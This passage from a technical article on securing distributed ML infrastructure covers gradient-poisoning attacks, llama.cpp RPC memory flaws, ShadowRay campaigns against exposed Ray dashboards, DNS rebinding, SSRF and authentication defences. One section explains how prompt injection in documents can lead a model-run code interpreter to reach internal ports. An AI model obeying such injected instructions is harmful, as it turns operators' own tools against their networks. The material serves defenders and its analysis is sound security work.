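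But the attacker has still moved the result. Sending (2, −1), the same gradient as worker A, would have moved it just as far, and no test for unusual values would reject that. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack based on this principle, in which a minority of colluding workers make small changes within the normal variation between honest workers. The attack damaged models protected by several of these rules, and in some cases planted hidden behaviour without lowering the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

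In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) showed that small changes can add up over many steps and cause an aggregation rule that considers only the current step to fail. They proposed using each worker's past gradients as well.

Krum and the median add traffic because they need to compare the workers' separate gradients, which ring all-reduce never collects in one place. All these methods also assume that most workers are honest, and their guarantees are weaker when honest workers train on very different data. They make sense when the workers belong to different people. In a company's own cluster, an outsider who can alter a gradient can often run code on the workers too, so it is usually better to block outside access.

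### Memory errors in llama.cpp's RPC backend

llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models, written in C and C++. Its RPC backend lets a main machine use the processors of other machines, each of which runs a program called rpc-server. By default, llama.cpp spreads the model's weights and KV cache over all the available devices in proportion to their memory.

*Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) describes the backend's own message format. Each message contains a command number, a length and a body of mostly integers. The server has a fixed list of commands, and its messages have no field for a Python function or a pickle. A stranger can still take control of the machine by sending a malicious tensor description.

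#### From a false address to running code

The client describes a tensor by giving the type of its numbers, its dimensions and the memory address on the server where the numbers begin. Suppose the server has set aside a buffer of 4,096 bytes starting at address 10,000. A tensor of 1,024 four-byte numbers starting at that address fills the buffer exactly. If the client claims 2,048 numbers instead, the tensor runs 4,096 bytes past the end of the buffer. If it gives 50,000 as the starting address, the tensor is entirely outside the buffer.

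The server therefore has to check that the tensor starts and ends inside the buffer. Python makes a similar check whenever a program reads an item from a list, and reports an error if the item does not exist. C and C++ normally don't, so the program reads or writes whatever is at the address.

Besides tensors, a running program's memory holds keys, other users' data and the addresses of the functions the program will run next. An attacker who can read outside the buffer can copy the keys and data. An attacker who can write outside it can replace a function address so that the program jumps to a location the attacker chose. The attacker can then often make the program run commands, even though the message contained only numbers and the decoder worked correctly.

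Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that an attacker does not know which address to write to. This defence fails if the server reveals an address. Rohlf found that llama.cpp's server did so in normal operation. When a client asked for a buffer, the server returned the buffer's actual memory address as its identifier and trusted the client to send that address back later.

#### Advisories from 2024 to 2026

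The project fixed three of these flaws in release b3561, in August 2024. An attacker could use the type field to read beyond a table in memory, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024). The address field allowed reading at any address, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024), and writing at any address, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-42479 Detail* (2024). The two reading flaws scored 5.3 each, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) gives the writing flaw 9.8. These scores rate each flaw separately, but an attacker could use the two reading flaws together to find out where to write.

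Despite the fixes, clients could still bypass the bounds check, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026). A tensor's description names the buffer it belongs to, and if the client gave zero for the buffer, the server skipped the check. Anyone who could connect to the port could therefore read and write the server's memory and run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

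Another flaw involved an address that was valid but out of date. The server can store a computation graph and run it again on request. According to MITRE's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026), a client could store a graph, free the memory it used, and have the server run the graph again after that memory had been reused for something else. This use-after-free error is harder to exploit, and the record listed no known exploitation in late August 2026.

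Two later reports concern other fields in the same tensor description. Debian's *CVE-2026-78147* covers the fields that select an operation and its settings, which the earlier fix did not check. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* covers the dimensions, where a bad value can make the server stop. The project's issue tracker automatically closed both reports because nobody had acted on them. VulDB, a private vulnerability database, assigned the CVE numbers, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) and *CVE-2026-86317* (2026).

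| Flaw | Cause | Possible result | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-42477 | Unchecked number type | Memory leak to the client | 5.3 | Fixed in b3561 |
| CVE-2024-42478 | Unchecked address | Reading any memory | 5.3 | Fixed in b3561 |
| CVE-2024-42479 | Unchecked address | Writing any memory | 9.8 | Fixed in b3561 |
| CVE-2026-34159 | Check skipped for buffer zero | Running code | 9.8 | Fixed in b8492 |
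| CVE-2026-39909 | Stored graph uses released memory | Running code | 8.1 (CVSS 3.1), 9.2 (CVSS 4.0) | Fixed in b8585 |
| CVE-2026-78147 | Unchecked operation and settings | Not specified | — | Report closed for inactivity |
| CVE-2026-86317 | Unchecked dimensions | Server stops | 6.9 | Report closed for inactivity |

The developers have fixed the tensor description one field at a time, and they must write a correct check for each new field or command. A safer design would stop accepting memory addresses from clients. Rohlf proposed part of this in July 2025, with a change that gave each buffer a random identifier for the server to look up in its own table. He noted that other fields still revealed addresses. Eight months later, NVD's description of CVE-2026-34159 still listed leaked buffer addresses as part of the attack.

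Rohlf also fuzzed the server, sending it large numbers of generated messages. The server crashed almost at once, often because commands arrived in an unexpected order. Some messages also made it try to reserve enormous amounts of memory, because it used the length the client supplied without checking it. These faults can stop the service even if they never lead to code execution.

Even with correct bounds checks, any client could use the machine's processors, because the server has no authentication. Rohlf considers the lack of authentication and a sandbox a worse weakness than the message handling. llama.cpp's developers call the backend a fragile proof of concept and warn in their documentation, "Never run the RPC server on an open network or in a sensitive environment!" llama.cpp's *Security Policy* repeats the advice for untrusted networks.

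By default, rpc-server listens only on the loopback address, which protects someone trying it out on one computer. To share work between machines, which is the backend's main purpose, the operator has to open the server to a network.

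## How internal ports come within an attacker's reach

vLLM, Ray and PyTorch rely on the operator's network to keep outsiders away from internal ports. But some servers accept connections on more networks than the operator specified, and some operators open a port to the whole internet. In other cases the connection starts inside the private network, so a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it. For example, a web page may send requests through a developer's browser, or a server may fetch a URL that a user supplied or run code that a language model wrote.

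### Servers that listen on every network

vLLM's PyNcclPipe moves KV cache blocks from one machine to another. The blocks travel between GPUs, while the machines' ordinary processors exchange short control messages, which the receiving process decodes with pickle. vLLM's developers meant this channel for private networks only, and operators gave its address in a setting, `--kv-ip`.

Suppose a machine has two network cards, one with the private address 10.0.0.5 and one that faces the internet. The operator sets `--kv-ip` to 10.0.0.5 and expects the channel to be reachable only from the private network. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), the TCPStore behind the channel listened on every interface, whatever address it received. The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8, let anyone who could reach the port through the public card send a pickled message and run code on the machine.

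The mismatch arose because one address seemed to serve two purposes. Processes that join the channel connect to it, and the process that hosts the store appears to listen on it, but TCPStore used it only for connecting. An operator would not notice this in normal use, because a server that listens on all addresses also answers on 10.0.0.5, where every process connects. The difference shows only in a list of the machine's open sockets, or when somebody tries the port from outside.

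Three parties reported the flaw independently. PyTorch's developers answered a private report by saying the behaviour was intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing the store to bind to the configured address. The flaw affected only vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only jobs that used PyNcclPipe with the older V0 engine. The fix that OSV lists changes the address the store listens on, so a hostile machine on the private network could still connect.

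As with SGLang's broker, which ignored its address setting, an operator could follow the instructions and still have an open port.

Sometimes the address setting works, and the operator exposes the port by choosing a routable address, meaning one that other machines can reach. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in LMCache, a program that stores KV caches for language-model servers. If the operator binds LMCache's multiprocess server to a routable address, attackers can run code on it without authenticating. The flaw had no fix when the article was published.

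An operator may also expose a port by choosing an address for another service. vLLM's optional gRPC port always uses the same address as its web server. If the operator binds the web server to a public address so that users can reach it, then turns on gRPC for a helper program, the commands that pause or shut down the engine are also available at the public address.

A firewall helps in all these cases because it works whichever address a program listens on. vLLM's security guide advises operators to block all incoming connections except those to the web server's port, and to let only trusted machines reach the ports used for internal communication. Blocking by default is safer than closing internal ports one by one, because the operator may not know that a library has opened a port.

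### Ray dashboards on the open internet

Ray's dashboard, a web page for watching and managing a cluster, shares its port with the Jobs interface, which runs any shell command. An operator who opens the port so that colleagues can see the dashboard also lets anyone who finds it run programs. According to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, Oligo Security disclosed on 26 March 2024 that attackers were already exploiting this, in a campaign its researchers named ShadowRay.

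Some of the exposure came from copied configurations. Oligo Security found that many ready-made templates for deploying Ray bind the dashboard to all interfaces, and that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, encouraged operators to do the same. The practical reason is that each container has its own loopback address, so the operator's other containers cannot reach a dashboard that listens only there. But binding to all interfaces is safe only if something else blocks access from the internet, and a template's author cannot know whether the person copying it has set that up.

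#### The campaign of 2023 and 2024

The attackers submitted jobs, as any Ray user would. The dashboard keeps a history of jobs and their commands, so the researchers could see what many of the attackers had done. Most of the clusters they identified and reported already contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine to the attacker's that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The history also shows that attackers copied the machines' password hashes several times.

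The researchers found many other secrets on the compromised machines, including keys to production databases, cloud accounts, Slack, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. In most cases, the evidence shows that the attackers could have taken these keys, but not that they did. Many clusters ran with root privileges, which allow a program to do anything on the machine, so little would have stopped the attackers.

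The oldest reverse shell in the job histories dates from 5 September 2023, almost seven months before the announcement. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) therefore dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The end date is the month of the disclosure, and attacks on open clusters did not necessarily stop then.

Oligo Security estimated that the potentially compromised machines were worth almost a billion dollars. Its article also puts the price of renting a GPU machine at up to $858,480 a year. The estimate is of the hardware's value, so it gives little indication of what the victims lost or the attackers earned.

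#### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, identified a second campaign, by different attackers who used the name IronErn440. These attackers were better organised, and they used Ray's own features at almost every stage:

1. They sent small test jobs to many dashboards. Each job made the machine that ran it contact a free public service that records such contacts, so the attackers learned which clusters would accept their commands.
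2. On each of these clusters, they asked Ray for a list of the machines and had its scheduler run their program on every one. They needed no further flaw, because placing work on chosen machines is what a scheduler is for.
3. The program counted the processors and GPUs and claimed about 60% of them for mining, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. The attackers gave the miners the names of ordinary system processes.
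4. A scheduled task on each machine fetched the latest version of the attackers' software every 15 minutes.
5. Some compromised clusters then sent the same jobs to other people's dashboards. The attackers also used clusters to flood other servers with connections.

Operators who relied on Ray's dashboard could easily miss the mining. On one cluster, the miner held 23.9 GB of GPU memory while the dashboard showed 0% GPU use. The attackers also removed rival groups' miners and blocked their connections, so a cluster could have several intruders in succession.

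Besides using computing time, the attackers took database credentials from jobs' settings, and one server gave them access to network storage with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language model wrote some of the attackers' code, because it contained explanatory comments and needless messages typical of such models. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since people also leave comments in code.

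The campaign may have begun in September 2024. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours. The campaign was still active when Lumelsky and Elbaz published their report on 18 November. Removing the accounts interrupted the supply of software to the clusters but left the clusters' ports open.

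#### What a count of exposed clusters measures

Oligo's researchers saw thousands of exposed Ray servers in 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz report over 200,000 for 2025 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. Their charts come from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records what answers. They describe the growth as tenfold in one caption, but a rise from a few thousand to 200,000 would be much larger.

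Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* puts the number of publicly accessible Ray nodes at over 5,000 but doesn't explain the method. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes the 230,000 as servers scanned during the campaign, whereas Lumelsky and Elbaz describe them as servers exposed to the internet. Neither description implies that there were 230,000 victims.

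A scan of this kind counts addresses that respond as Ray would, which in some respects overstates the number of vulnerable clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and that they confirmed only a portion, of unstated size, as vulnerable or compromised. Two addresses may also lead to the same cluster. Since Ray 2.52.0, released eight days after their article, a dashboard may require a token and still be visible to a scanner.

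In other respects, the scan undercounts the machines an attacker could reach. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active machines but might appear in a scan as a single address. The scan also misses clusters that are open to everyone in a company but closed to the internet, and copies of Ray running on developers' laptops.

In 2024, Oligo Security found hundreds of clusters that attackers had entered. This figure is a minimum, because it covers only the clusters that the researchers found. It may still be more informative than the larger, later figures, which show that exposure is common but are a poor guide to the number of victims.

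### A web page that reaches a developer's own machine

Binding the Ray dashboard to loopback on a developer's laptop blocks direct connections from other computers. The developer's browser can still connect because it runs on the same laptop, and almost every site the developer visits can run scripts in that browser.

Before version 2.52.0, two defences guarded the Jobs interface against such a script. One was the browser's same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading another site's replies and from sending it many kinds of request without permission. The other was a check in Ray that refused job submissions whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla". Browsers identify themselves in this header, and for historical reasons all the common ones begin it with that word.

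In a code comment, the developers described the check as "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass", on the assumption that scripts cannot change the header. GCVE's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025), a copy of Ray's advisory, reproduces the comment. But the standard for web requests does let scripts change the header, and Firefox and Safari follow the standard. A bug in Chrome prevents this, so its users were safe from this attack.

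Changing the header would not have been enough, because the same-origin policy still applied. Attackers can get round the policy with DNS rebinding, which exploits the way browsers decide what counts as the same site. In outline, the whole attack, CVE-2025-62593, works as follows:

1. The developer opens a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. The browser looks up the site's name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and loads the page from the attacker's server.
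2. The attacker, who controls the directory entry for that name, changes it to the loopback address.
3. The script on the page sends a request to the same name. The browser now connects to the laptop itself, but because the name has not changed, it treats Ray as part of the attacker's site and lets the script send what it likes.
4. The script replaces the User-Agent header, so Ray's check passes, and Ray runs the command in the job.

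The developer only has to visit the page. The researcher who built the attack, then at the security company Socket, reported that it worked several times on macOS, on different home networks around Seattle. The test was small, but it shows that the attack was practical. The researcher guessed that few corporate networks would block DNS rebinding.

The attacker can also point the domain name at another machine on the developer's network. The browser then passes commands to a Ray cluster that has no connection to the internet, and the commands appear to come from a colleague's computer.

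OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the flaw a critical score of 9.4. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one level lower, as Important, because it requires both DNS rebinding and an action by the user. The lower rating is reasonable compared with flaws that need no user action, but here the user only has to visit a web page, which a developer has no practical way to avoid.

#### The fix and the CISA listing

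Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the header check with what Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, calls proper browser-origin controls. Such controls generally use details that the browser attaches to a request, such as the site it came from, and that scripts cannot alter. Saglam writes for Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, and mentions further hardening in later releases. The optional tokens in the same version would also have stopped the attack, because a script on another site cannot read or guess a token.

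Browser makers have also begun to restrict web pages' access to local networks. Ray's advisory notes that browser makers had known of DNS rebinding for 19 years and that Chrome's developers withdrew an earlier attempt at such restrictions, so it recommends upgrading Ray regardless of browser protections.

On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave US federal civilian agencies until 20 August to act. CISA does not publish how attackers use the flaws it lists. The Next Web reports that CISA marked this flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown. Saglam accepts the listing as accurate.

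It is therefore unclear whether the attackers went through browsers. One clue comes from RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that the security company Bitsight first observed in May 2025. According to Bitsight's *RondoDox Botnet*, its researchers began to follow the botnet because it sent heavy traffic to their honeypots. According to HEAL Security, which republished an account of the findings, the botnet's operators were exploiting CVE-2025-62593 before the CVE was published.

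But a honeypot is a server that waits for connections, and nobody is using a browser on it. A botnet that connects directly to an exposed Ray server doesn't need DNS rebinding and can set the User-Agent header to any value. Bitsight may therefore have seen the same kind of attack as ShadowRay under another CVE number.

Upgrading is enough to stop the attack through a browser, and Saglam tells users it is all they need to do. But a botnet could still submit jobs to an upgraded dashboard that is open to the internet, unless the operator also closed the port or turned on token authentication.

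Saglam also advises developers to bind the dashboard to loopback, and says that attackers exploited the flaw through a dashboard open to the office network. The advice is good because it shuts out other computers, but it would not prevent the attack Saglam describes, in which the browser reaches Ray through loopback.

### Requests that a server makes for its users

Many servers fetch web addresses that their users supply, as vLLM does with images. In server-side request forgery, a hostile user supplies the address of a machine on a private network that the server can reach but the user cannot.

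Cloud metadata services are a common target. A rented machine can query such a service at a fixed internal address for information about itself, and the reply may include temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. vLLM's guide identifies these services and other internal endpoints as targets, and vLLM's list of approved domains is meant to protect them. The list also applies to files that users name in batch jobs, which an operator might overlook because those requests don't go through the web server.

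The attack is limited in vLLM because the server downloads images with GET requests, while submitting a job to Ray requires a POST request and TCPStore does not use HTTP. The server also expects an image, so a text reply would normally cause an error, though the error message could reveal part of the text. A user is therefore more likely to learn which internal services exist, or to trigger one that acts on a GET request, than to run code directly.

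Attackers have also used this method successfully against MLflow, a program for recording machine-learning experiments and managing models. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they exploited a critical flaw, CVE-2026-64849, to send web requests to internal endpoints and steal credentials and other secrets. MLflow does not coordinate workers as Ray does, but it often runs on the same private networks, and attackers may be able to use stolen cloud credentials to reach the rest of the network without exploiting the flaw again.

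### Code that a model writes

vLLM can connect a language model to tools, such as a Python interpreter that runs code the model has written and returns the result. It enables no tools by default, but operators can turn on a demonstration set. The Python interpreter in that set comes from a separate package and runs the code in a Docker container.

The container isolates the code from the server's files but, by default, not from the network. vLLM's developers warn that code in the container may be able to reach the local network, cloud metadata services and PyTorch's distributed ports. An attacker can exploit this even if the model isn't malicious, by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. The model may follow those instructions when it writes its next program.

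This gives an attacker more than a forged request does, because a program can open any connection and send any bytes, including a pickled message to a worker that decodes pickle, while a server that downloads images sends only one kind of message. vLLM's guide describes this as a risk, not as an attack that has happened.

What the code can reach depends on how the container is connected. Docker normally puts containers on a small network of their own that is linked to the host, and a service that listens on all the host's interfaces generally listens on that link too. The code may therefore be able to reach TCPStore's port even if the operator has blocked it on the public network card. If the container shares the host's network, the code can also reach ports bound to loopback, which are usually the most private ones on the machine.

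Operators can exclude the Python interpreter while allowing other tools. vLLM's developers regard the supplied interpreter as a reference implementation, so they suggest building a stricter sandbox for production.

### What network isolation stops

An isolated network needs rules that control both who can reach the job's machines and what those machines can reach. Operators often set rules for incoming traffic but leave outgoing traffic open, because jobs need to download packages, models and data.

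| Route | What isolation stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A port that listens on every interface | Connections from other networks, if a firewall blocks the port | Connections from machines and containers inside the network |
| A dashboard open to the internet | Every direct request from outside, once the operator closes the port | Requests from a machine inside that an attacker has taken over |
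| A web page in a browser | Requests from browsers on computers that cannot reach the cluster | Requests to Ray on the developer's own computer, and from any browser allowed to reach the cluster |
| An address that the server fetches for a user | Requests to internal machines, if outgoing rules forbid them | Requests to services that the server needs to reach |
| Code that a model writes | All connections, if the container has no network access | Connections to whatever the container's network reaches |

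Isolation is hardest on a developer's laptop, because the browser and Ray run on the same machine with no firewall between them. Only a change to Ray or the browser helps there, such as the origin controls in Ray 2.52.0.

Rules on outgoing traffic would also have hindered the ShadowRay attackers after they got in. Mining programs have to contact a central server, and the second campaign's software depended on regular downloads from GitLab and GitHub. Blocking unusual ports would have achieved little, since the miners used encrypted connections on port 443, the standard HTTPS port. A list of approved destinations would have stopped the connections to the mining servers, but it might not have stopped the downloads, because many research teams would put GitHub on the list for their own work.

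Isolation also doesn't restrict the machines inside the boundary. Saglam notes that every host within Ray's perimeter is in effect authorised to submit work, and recommends making the perimeter as small as the job allows. Even a small perimeter around a public service has to include the machine that receives users' requests.

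## Authentication, encryption and endpoint filtering

Network isolation still lets every machine inside the perimeter send commands, so a server that should accept commands from only some of them has to check who is calling. Until November 2025, open-source Ray had no such check on its dashboard or Jobs interface, and operators who wanted one had to put another program in front of the cluster.

### Ray's shared token

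A Ray token is a secret string shared by every machine in a cluster and every client that connects to it. Ray accepts only requests that carry the token.

#### Creating and storing the token

Only a few commands create a token, according to Ray's documentation for version 2.61. A Python program that starts a new cluster on its own machine creates one if it finds none. `ray up`, which launches a cluster on rented machines, does the same and copies the token to the head node, which then copies it to every worker machine it launches. An operator who starts each machine by hand has to generate the token file first and copy it to the others. Worker machines never create tokens, because a token made on a worker could not match the cluster's.

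Ray looks for the token first in an environment variable, then in a file whose path is set in a second environment variable, and finally in a default file in the user's home directory. If the second variable is set but Ray cannot read the file, Ray stops instead of trying the default file. This is sensible for someone who uses several clusters, because a silent fallback could send one cluster's token to another.

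The file stores the token as plain text, so on a shared machine its owner has to prevent other users from reading it. Ray's developers still prefer the file to putting the token in an environment variable, which other code can read.

#### Sending and checking the token

When a researcher submits a job from a laptop, Ray's client puts a token in the Authorization header of the HTTP request, and the server compares it with the token that the cluster started with. According to *Token Authentication*, a guide for Ray's own developers, the server returns a 401 error if the token is missing and a 403 error if it is wrong. If the token is correct, Ray runs the job's shell command.

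The job then starts tasks on other machines through gRPC. Ray puts the same token in each call's metadata, a set of short fields sent alongside the message. The server can therefore reject callers without a valid token before decoding the function inside the message. A method allowlist cannot do this if the method's name is part of a pickle, because the server must unpickle the name to read it.

Most of Ray's gRPC code is in C++. One shared routine opens connections and attaches the authentication token, and the servers share the code that compares it. Calls fail if a developer opens a connection some other way, so the mistake is noticed at once. HTTP services carry more risk because developers have to add the token check to each new service by hand. If a developer forgets, the service answers unauthenticated requests, and tests of normal use will not reveal the mistake.

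Dashboard users type the token into the browser once. The server then sets a cookie that lasts up to 30 days. Scripts cannot read this cookie, and the browser does not send it with requests from other sites.

Ray's token authentication exempts some connections between processes on the same machine, such as those to Ray's shared-memory store (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). Operators can also exempt the endpoints that report performance figures, so that monitoring programs can read the figures without a token that would also let them run code.

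#### When the two sides disagree

In Ray 2.61, a caller and a cluster must use the same authentication mode and the same token. Ray never falls back to running without authentication.

| Cluster's setting | Caller's setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Same token | The call works |
| Token | Different token | Ray rejects the call |
| Token | No token available | The call fails before connecting |
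| Token | Authentication disabled | Ray rejects the call |
| Authentication disabled | Token | Ray rejects the call |
| Authentication disabled | Authentication disabled | The call works |

A cluster with authentication disabled rejects requests that carry a token. If it accepted them, a researcher who had set up a token could go on believing that the cluster was protected. This also affects operators who place their own web proxy in front of the dashboard. If the proxy adds an Authorization header for its own purposes, it has to remove the header before forwarding the request, or the cluster will refuse it.

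#### Why the token needs encryption

The token crosses the network with every request, and Ray does not encrypt it. Anyone who can watch an unencrypted connection can copy the token and use it as the researcher does. The HMAC that Nvidia adopted for TensorRT-LLM avoids this weakness because the sender never transmits the key.

The token also doesn't identify the server. If an attacker redirects the researcher's connection to a machine the attacker controls, the client sends that machine the token. TLS prevents both attacks if the client checks the server's certificate. Ray's developers suggest an SSH tunnel, a proxy that handles TLS, or a private network that encrypts all its traffic. For a cluster on one machine, they recommend no encryption, assuming that its user trusts everyone else who uses the machine.

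Tokens do not expire, so a stolen one works until the operator replaces it, which requires stopping the cluster, restarting it with a new token and giving every client a copy. `ray up` reuses the token already on the operator's machine, so every cluster launched from one laptop has the same token unless the operator chooses otherwise. A token stolen from a small test cluster would then give access to the others too. KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes, avoids this by generating a separate token for each cluster.

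### From optional to default

Ray introduced token authentication in version 2.52.0. Piwheels' *ray* dates that release to 21 November 2025, the day of Saglam's announcement. Saglam's later article dates it to 26 November, the day Ray published its advisory on the browser attack.

The announcement of token authentication in Ray 2.52.0 described it as "opt-out", but operators had to turn it on. NVD published a vulnerability about this on 27 November, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). A newly installed cluster accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the finding to Jonathan Leitschuh and scores it 9.3. VulnCheck lists only version 2.52.0 as affected, so an operator could conclude that older versions are safer, but those versions had no token authentication to turn on.

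Anyscale said from the start that it would change the default. In August 2026, Saglam still described the feature as opt-in and promised a timeline. Ray's documentation gives two stages:

- From version 2.59, a program that starts a cluster on its own machine uses a token automatically. An operator who starts a head node by hand gets authentication only if a token already exists. Otherwise the cluster starts unprotected and logs a warning.
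- From version 2.61, every cluster uses a token unless the operator disables authentication on every machine. A head node without a token refuses to start.

Version 2.60.1 was the newest Ray release on PyPI on 29 November 2026, so Ray had reached the first stage but not the second. Under the 2.59 rules, a multi-machine cluster, the kind operators most often place on a network, can still start without protection.

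The rollout is slow because once every machine and client needs the token, an upgrade disconnects any that have not received it. The 2.59 rules already cause a similar problem. Workers do not turn on authentication automatically, so a worker cannot join a protected head node until its operator changes a setting, even if the token file is on the worker's machine. An operator in a hurry might respond by disabling authentication everywhere.

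### What one shared secret cannot do

Everyone who uses a Ray cluster presents the same token, so Ray cannot determine from a request who sent it. If a job deletes a dataset, investigators cannot use the token to find out who submitted the job. When someone leaves the team, the operator must replace the token for everyone to revoke that person's access.

The token also does not limit what callers can do. Someone who only needs to view the dashboard receives the same token as someone who runs jobs. Temporary access is in practice permanent, because a submitted program can normally read the token from the machines it runs on.

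#### Kubernetes access control

Since version 2.55.0, released in April 2026, Ray can delegate access decisions to Kubernetes, which already keeps accounts for people and programs, with rules about what each may do. According to Ray's guide, when a caller presents a credential, Ray first queries Kubernetes to identify the account it belongs to (authentication), then to check whether that account has the `ray:write` permission on this particular cluster (authorization).

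Each user therefore has their own credential, which may be an ordinary cloud login. An administrator can let one person use the test cluster and another use both clusters, and can withdraw access by deleting the rule that grants it. The deletion can take up to five minutes to take effect because Ray caches recently checked credentials.

`ray:write` is the only permission in the guide, and a caller who has it can run anything. Kubernetes access control determines who may enter each cluster but does not restrict what they do there. A user's program also runs in a container that holds the cluster's own credential, which Ray's processes use to call one another. A program that copied this credential might keep its access for some time after the administrator removed its author's access.

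Some suppliers combine these measures. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a platform for running AI workloads, enforces network isolation, authenticated traffic and controlled user access for Ray clusters, so individual research teams do not have to set them up.

### vLLM's key covers part of the server

vLLM also has a shared secret, the API key, but checks it only on web paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. vLLM's security guide lists many paths outside these prefixes, and some of them do the same work as protected ones.

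| What the caller wants | Path that requires the key | Path that does not |
|---|---|---|
| An answer from the model | `/v1/chat/completions` | `/invocations` |
| A score for a pair of texts | `/v1/score` | `/score` |
| A ranking of documents | `/v1/rerank` | `/rerank` |
| To load a LoRA adapter | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | None listed |
| To replace the model's weights | None listed | `/update_weights` |
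| To pause the service | None listed | `/pause` |

The `/invocations` path, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, lets anyone use the model without the key. Some paths can reasonably stay open, such as the health check, which monitoring systems have to call. But an operator who sets a key and sees `/v1/chat/completions` reject a request without it has no reason to suspect that the same server would accept an unauthenticated command to pause.

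The key also has a weakness on the paths it does cover. If the operator has allowed adapters to be loaded while the server runs, the loading path accepts the same key that customers use to send prompts, so any customer could change the model's behaviour for everyone else.

The optional gRPC port does not check the key, so a caller can also generate text there without limit or credentials. Web paths added by plugins are also unprotected unless they begin with one of the four prefixes or the plugin's author has written a separate check.

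### A reverse proxy with a path allowlist

vLLM's developers warn operators not to rely on the key alone, and recommend a reverse proxy as the most effective remedy. A reverse proxy is a server that receives users' requests and passes them on to the real one. nginx and Envoy are common examples. With a path allowlist, it passes on requests for approved paths and refuses the rest.

A public chat service might need only two paths, `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models`, which lists the available models. If the operator permits only these, the proxy rejects a request for `/invocations` or `/update_weights` before it reaches vLLM. Permitting every path that begins with `/v1` would also expose the path for loading adapters.

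The allowlist keeps working when a new release of vLLM adds a path, because the proxy refuses that path until the operator approves it.

The proxy works only if clients cannot bypass it. If it runs on the same machine as vLLM, the operator can bind vLLM to loopback, which also moves the gRPC port to loopback. If the proxy runs on a different machine, a firewall must allow only the proxy to connect to vLLM. In either case, the proxy does not affect the PyTorch or ZeroMQ ports.

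The operator can also use the proxy to give each customer a separate credential, record who sent each request and limit how many requests each customer sends. vLLM's developers suggest using the proxy to protect the shared cache too, by attaching each customer's own secret salt and making sure that image identifiers from one customer never match another's. They do not consider salts enough to isolate customers, and recommend a separate copy of vLLM for each customer who needs isolation.

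Filtering by path is too coarse for some interfaces, including vLLM's `/collective_rpc`. Ray's Jobs interface uses the same path for listing jobs (GET) and submitting them (POST). An operator who wants to let colleagues see the list of jobs without letting them submit any has to filter by HTTP method as well.

### Certificates and encrypted sockets

In mutual TLS, both the client and the server prove their identities, whereas in ordinary TLS only the server does. Each process has a private key and a certificate, in which an authority that both sides trust links the key to a name. When a trainer connects to a server, each checks the other's certificate and makes the other prove that it holds the matching private key, which never crosses the network.

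Mutual TLS fills several of the gaps in Ray's token. A server can distinguish the trainer from the monitoring program by the names in their certificates, and the operator can revoke one certificate without replacing the others. Certificates can also expire after a day or an hour. But somebody has to run the certificate authority and renew the certificates on every machine. gRPC supports mutual TLS directly. Programs without built-in support can use a sidecar, a helper process on each machine that encrypts their connections.

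ZeroMQ's built-in encryption, CurveZMQ, does not use certificates. Each server has a pair of keys, and a client must know the server's public key before it connects, so an impostor cannot complete the exchange. For vLLM's older engine, CurveZMQ would have had the same strengths and limits as signing the messages.

A CurveZMQ server accepts any client that knows the server's public key unless the developer adds a check of clients' public keys. Encryption without this check hides messages from people watching the network, but the server may still accept commands from a stranger.

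TCPStore has no equivalent, so operators have to protect it from outside, by encrypting the whole network or isolating it. The choice matters to organisations that must follow FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptography, because, according to vLLM's guide, network isolation is not cryptography and does not satisfy a rule that requires encryption in transit. The guide suggests a mutual TLS sidecar or IPsec, which encrypts traffic between machines below the level of individual programs.

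#### Protection inside the processor

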